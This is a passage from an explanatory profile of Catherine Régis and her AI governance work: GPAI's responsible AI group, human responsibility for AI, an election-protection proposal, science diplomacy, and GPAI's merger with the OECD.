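The project's prototype calibrated several models for several locations at once and kept the values they shared consistent. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. The algorithm starts with many sets of values and scores how well each one fits the data. It keeps the better sets, mixes them, makes small random changes and repeats the process. The project's version optimized for several goals at once, so it could search for a good compromise when values that fit one place very well fit another badly.

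The team then combined the calibrated models into an ensemble. Suppose a region has 1,000 people in hospital at the peak of an outbreak, and three models predict 800, 1,100 and 1,150. Their average is about 1,017, which is closer than any of the three, because the low estimate offsets the high ones. For a simple average, the general rule is:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − variance of their predictions

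By this measure, the ensemble always does at least as well as its members do on average, but it can do worse than the best one. If the three models predicted 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, their average of 1,200 would be worse than the first model's estimate. Shared assumptions make the models more likely to err in the same direction, so the project's insistence on consistency could weaken one of the main advantages of an ensemble.

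According to the OECD's summary of the 2024 report, the ensemble was nevertheless more accurate than any individual model. This is plausible because independent work by the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many research teams, also found that its ensemble was more reliable overall than the individual models. But the project's result came from a prototype, after the emergency phase of COVID-19 had ended. A model that fits a past outbreak may still do badly on a new disease, or when people change their behaviour.

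In 2023, the project recommended closer ties between modellers and decision-makers, a way to adjust policies as model results changed, and a public supply of data. One of its partners, Covid Modelling Aotearoa, had already advised New Zealand's government during the pandemic. This shows that officials will use such models when they have a working relationship with the modellers, but the advice came from earlier work, and no health ministry is known to have used the combined model.

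## What has Régis said about responsible AI and cooperation between countries?

Régis has argued that people and institutions, not AI systems, are responsible for what AI does, and that countries need shared forums to govern it. Her main example was GPAI. Critics thought two countries controlled too much of its work and that it produced too little of practical use. In mid-2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work, which gave governments more control over what experts could publish under GPAI's name.

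### People are responsible, not AI systems

In GPAI's December 2023 report on the working group, Régis and Chatila wrote that those who shape AI tools should take responsibility for them, follow the law and consider an ethical framework that includes human rights. They rejected the idea that responsible AI means giving AI systems "some kind of 'responsibility' for their actions and decisions", because that would relieve people, governments and organisations of their own responsibility.

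They also thought it was too narrow to ask only whether people can trust a system's results. Their definition covers how and why people design a system and who takes part. Suppose an employer wants software that reads workers' faces for signs of boredom. Even if the software were perfectly accurate, the employer would have to justify monitoring workers' moods and involve them in the decision.

The definition rules out making an AI system liable for the harm it causes. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused, but this never became EU law. After its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, Air Canada made a similar argument, suggesting in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia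 rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

It is less clear how to divide responsibility when several parties contribute to a harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour and the patient loses $100,000 in income. The software company had tested the system mostly on younger patients, the hospital had skipped its own tests, and the doctor had trusted the result without checking it. A court assigns 50% of the blame to the company, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the doctor, but the company is bankrupt. Some legal systems make each party pay only its own share, so the patient gets $50,000. Others let the patient claim the full amount from any party, so the hospital or the doctor may have to cover the company's share. Both rules fit the definition, because both keep responsibility with people and institutions.

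Régis later addressed part of this problem. She told Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, that she was interested in ways to monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle and to provide remedies when something goes wrong. Monitoring can show, for example, whether the doctor saw a warning and ignored it, but lawmakers still have to decide who pays.

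Régis still held the same general view in September 2026. In a French interview, Augereau's *Colloque en lumière* (2026), she described AI as a technology shaped by human choices, which people can therefore question, regulate and steer. She was presenting *Juger l'IA* ("Judging AI"), a mock trial in which researchers and students play the judge, prosecutor, lawyer and witnesses. A real chatbot takes part live, and the audience gives the verdict. Putting the technology itself on trial fits slightly awkwardly with her view that humans should answer for AI. She chose the format because she thinks a trial makes people listen to both sides.

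### Why Régis wanted a forum like GPAI

In her 2022 interview with Mila, Régis said the coming years would be decisive for AI. She thought it vital to have "spaces like GPAI", where many kinds of actors could work together on projects for the common good. She valued GPAI's attempt to connect theory with practice and its mix of academics, companies, governments, civil society and international organisations. She was also convinced that the field could do better on governance, diversity and equity.

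The argument is strongest for problems that no single party can solve. In the group's social media project, researchers had the questions, platforms had the data, and governments could persuade the two to talk. But no company had to cooperate, which is the main weakness of a voluntary forum.

Régis also spoke about the exclusion of women from AI in Taylor & Francis's interview *Inspiring women in AI*. She estimated that men make up 75% to 80% of the AI workforce. She said she had seen women left out of panels, conferences and research projects, and had met resistance to including them. She advised pointing out the exclusion openly and finding allies, both women and men. Before proposing projects on gender equality in AI, she often spoke to colleagues to gain their support. She did not say whether this included GPAI's gender project, which she helped propose. She also called for more women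 mentors, and urged women who lead organisations to learn about AI so that they can influence how their organisations use it.

### What science diplomacy means

Régis said in the same interview that co-chairing the group made her realise how important international relations and "scientific diplomacy" are in governing AI. IVADO's profile of her defines science diplomacy as building the leadership and communication skills that connect science with diplomacy in policymaking.

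Others define it more broadly. When Université Laval (2024) announced plans for a separate research chair with Sorbonne Université, it described an exchange in both directions. Scientists provide knowledge that helps countries cooperate, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate negotiations. Diplomats help scientists work across borders. The European physics laboratory CERN, for instance, exists because governments signed a treaty to create it.

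These aims can conflict. A government may fund scientists partly to improve its standing abroad, and may then dislike findings that embarrass it. GPAI faced a similar problem because governments appointed its experts, who were supposed to be independent.

Régis took up the subject during her first year as co-chair, when she was a fellow in the science diplomacy programme of the UN's training institute, UNITAR. She now holds an international chair on science diplomacy and the global governance of AI, funded by the Fonds de recherche du Québec. According to her Mila biography, one of her main goals is to help policymakers share the benefits of AI fairly between nations.

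### A plan to protect elections

Régis's most detailed proposal for international cooperation concerns elections. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the Ballot Box*, recommended four actions:

1. Governments should update electoral rules, for example by banning misleading AI-generated content meant to influence an election.
2. Political parties should adopt a code of conduct on AI.
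3. Electoral authorities should put an independent team in charge of preventing and responding to AI-driven disruption.
4. Governments should create "International AI Electoral Trustkeepers" and agree on how to help each other investigate interference.

Countries can carry out the first three actions on their own. The fourth is for attacks that cross borders, especially those on countries without the staff or tools to detect them. The brief's examples include Romania, whose foreign intelligence service reported in December 2024 that Russia had tried to influence the presidential election with AI-generated content and accounts. Régis and colleagues also thought Russia was probably behind some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral authority. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the election.

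The Trustkeepers would be a group of experts and institutions that countries could ask for help. They would offer tools and advice, monitor high-risk elections in real time and send rapid-response teams. Investigators would also rely on mutual legal assistance, in which one country formally asks another for evidence. If a fake video in Brazil came from an account on a Canadian server, for example, Brazilian prosecutors could ask Canada for the account's records. Canada would collect them in a form that a Brazilian court could accept.

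Legal assistance works poorly when the attacker's government is responsible. Russia, for example, would be unlikely to help Romania investigate the Russian government. Romania could still seek evidence from friendlier countries that host the platforms or servers, but it might never reach the people who gave the orders. The Trustkeepers would also need clear permission from the country they were helping, because a losing candidate could easily accuse a foreign team of interfering. Régis and colleagues said the system would have to be transparent to protect fundamental rights, but left open who would appoint the Trustkeepers and who would decide when to send them.

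Régis did not necessarily want a new organisation. "We already have international structures in place," she told Leszczynski and Bordoni of Vatican News, adding that these structures needed AI expertise. The brief suggested strengthening the UN's Electoral Assistance Division, or using the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to train the Trustkeepers. Using an existing body would save time, but the Trustkeepers would be bound by that body's limits. The UN division, for instance, helps member states run elections and does not police other states that interfere in them.

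Régis has continued to work on the subject in Quebec. IVADO, where she directs social innovation and international policy, proposed a code of conduct for the province's political parties in 2025. She was also due to open and help close *Démocraties à l'épreuve de l'IA*, an October 2026 event on foreign interference and online violence against women in politics. IVADO organised it with CEIMIA, the centre that had supported her GPAI group.

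### Common limits on dangerous AI

In December 2024, CIFAR named Régis and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-directors of its research programme for the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. Régis told Brooks that countries needed to coordinate to limit market concentration, protect human rights and agree on "red lines". A red line is something that all countries agree not to allow, such as an AI system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. She also wanted to reduce the "AI divide" between countries that have the computing power, data and skills to benefit from AI and those that do not.

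GPAI was badly placed to set red lines, because its rules left defence and new high-level norms to other bodies. It was better suited to addressing the AI divide, which the group made a small attempt to reduce by mentoring African teams.

In the same interview, Régis cited Canada's role in creating GPAI as an example of the country's leadership in AI governance. She did not mention that GPAI had merged with the OECD's AI work five months earlier, or say what GPAI had achieved.

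### What critics said about GPAI

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI* (Brookings, 2024). He had led the OECD directorate that handled AI policy, so he knew GPAI well but was not a neutral judge of its merger with the OECD.

In his account, Canada and France originally wanted an "International Panel on AI" modelled on the IPCC. The United States didn't join until 2020, partly to influence the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. The founders changed the name because the Trump administration wanted no association with climate change.

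Wyckoff thought Canada and France kept too much control. Their centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups, and other governments felt little ownership of the results. The arrangement also made funding difficult, because governments can rarely give money to another government's centre. GPAI had attracted members by telling them contributions would be small or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover. Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

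He considered the confusion over GPAI's purpose even more damaging. Many experts believed they would help make policy, but the United States and some large European countries thought policy belonged to governments and wanted GPAI to provide practical tools. According to Wyckoff, this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI, a way to classify AI systems and a method for tracking AI incidents.

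The working group's record partly supports him. It published many detailed reports, but few governments are known to have used them.

The non-binding status of GPAI's work does not fully explain this. The OECD's AI principles are not binding either, yet the G20 based its own principles on them, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in much the same way as the OECD does. Advice can influence law if the right officials want it and trust its source. The OECD already had regular working relationships with those officials, while GPAI had to build its own.

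GPAI's limited membership also drew criticism. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI's. Wyckoff saw membership as GPAI's clearest success because it had nearly doubled in four years. He also argued that smaller groups of like-minded countries can act faster and their agreements can later spread to others.

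GPAI's defenders responded to criticism that it overlapped with other forums by saying that the forums could support each other. Japan chaired both GPAI and the G7 in 2023, and a Japanese speaker at the UN's Internet Governance Forum welcomed the chance to combine their work (IGF, 2023). But many of the same governments were paying for two secretariats and two expert networks on AI.

### How the merger changed GPAI

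The immediate reason for the merger was administrative. GPAI (2024) explained in a concept note that the OECD's agreement to host its Secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, so members extended the old one by six months. They considered moving the Secretariat out of the OECD, but in March 2024 they chose a joint partnership under GPAI's name. OECD (2024) announced the partnership at a summit in New Delhi that July.

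The new partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They all have an equal say and decide by consensus. Under the concept note, countries outside the OECD would pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 under the old GPAI, and the OECD's core budget would cover most of the Secretariat's costs. With eight such countries in 2026, the fees total only €160,000. Relying on the OECD's budget should make GPAI's funding more stable, but it also leaves GPAI financially dependent on the OECD's members.

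GPAI's experts joined the OECD's expert network in a single community. Member governments nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of fields, regions and genders. The working groups' co-chairs can speak in the Plenary, the partnership's main decision-making body, but cannot vote.

For the experts, the biggest change was in how reports are written and approved. In Régis's time, project leads were mainly responsible for their own reports. Under the new rules, the Secretariat drafts an outline with the experts, takes comments from governments, and then writes the full document in consultation with the experts. The Plenary must approve the result before GPAI can publish it under its own name and the OECD's.

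This gives governments more reason to use a report, but it also lets them block one. If experts criticised a member's use of facial recognition, for example, that member could refuse to approve the report. The experts could still publish it under a separate "affiliated" brand after giving governments three weeks to comment, but they would have to find their own funding.

Several of the working group's reports came out in November and December 2024, after the merger, but experts had planned them under the old rules. They therefore carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. The OECD added a similar notice to the group's 2023 report when reposting it in May 2025, so Régis and Chatila's definition of responsible AI is not official GPAI policy.

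### GPAI in 2026 and the new UN bodies

By 2026, GPAI had 46 member countries, the EU and more than 500 experts, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February. New members must show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Saudi Arabia's record of imprisoning people for what they post online is hard to reconcile with that condition.

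At their February meeting, ministers praised the merger and said GPAI had built "important bridges" between research and policy (GPAI, 2026). This is weak evidence of success, because the ministers were judging their own organisation. Their list of priorities is more informative and includes tracking national AI policies, measuring computing capacity and studying AI in agriculture.

Much of GPAI's recent work consists of research and tools for governments. In June 2026, the OECD scheduled the first release of an AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments review their policies and find examples from elsewhere. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), also part of GPAI's work, used interviews to examine how organisations build and govern AI agents, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision. Another project collects companies' voluntary reports on how they manage the risks of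 advanced AI, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series analysing them. Practical trials like those in Régis's time continue mainly at the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo.

According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a forum for all UN member states, including China and the many countries outside GPAI. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which is closer to the IPCC-style body that Canada and France first wanted. Régis wrote a 2025 policy paper for Mila on the panel's development.

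Yoshua Bengio, Régis's predecessor at GPAI, chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Several other people from Mila contributed to the panel's first report, Mila noted when it was released in July 2026. According to Inter Press Service, the co-chairs told reporters that the report assesses the evidence on AI but makes no policy recommendations. Leaving out recommendations may help the panel avoid the confusion between research and policymaking that troubled GPAI.

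Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report had not made clear what independence meant or how the panel would protect it. Virginia Dignum had been a member of GPAI's responsible AI group.
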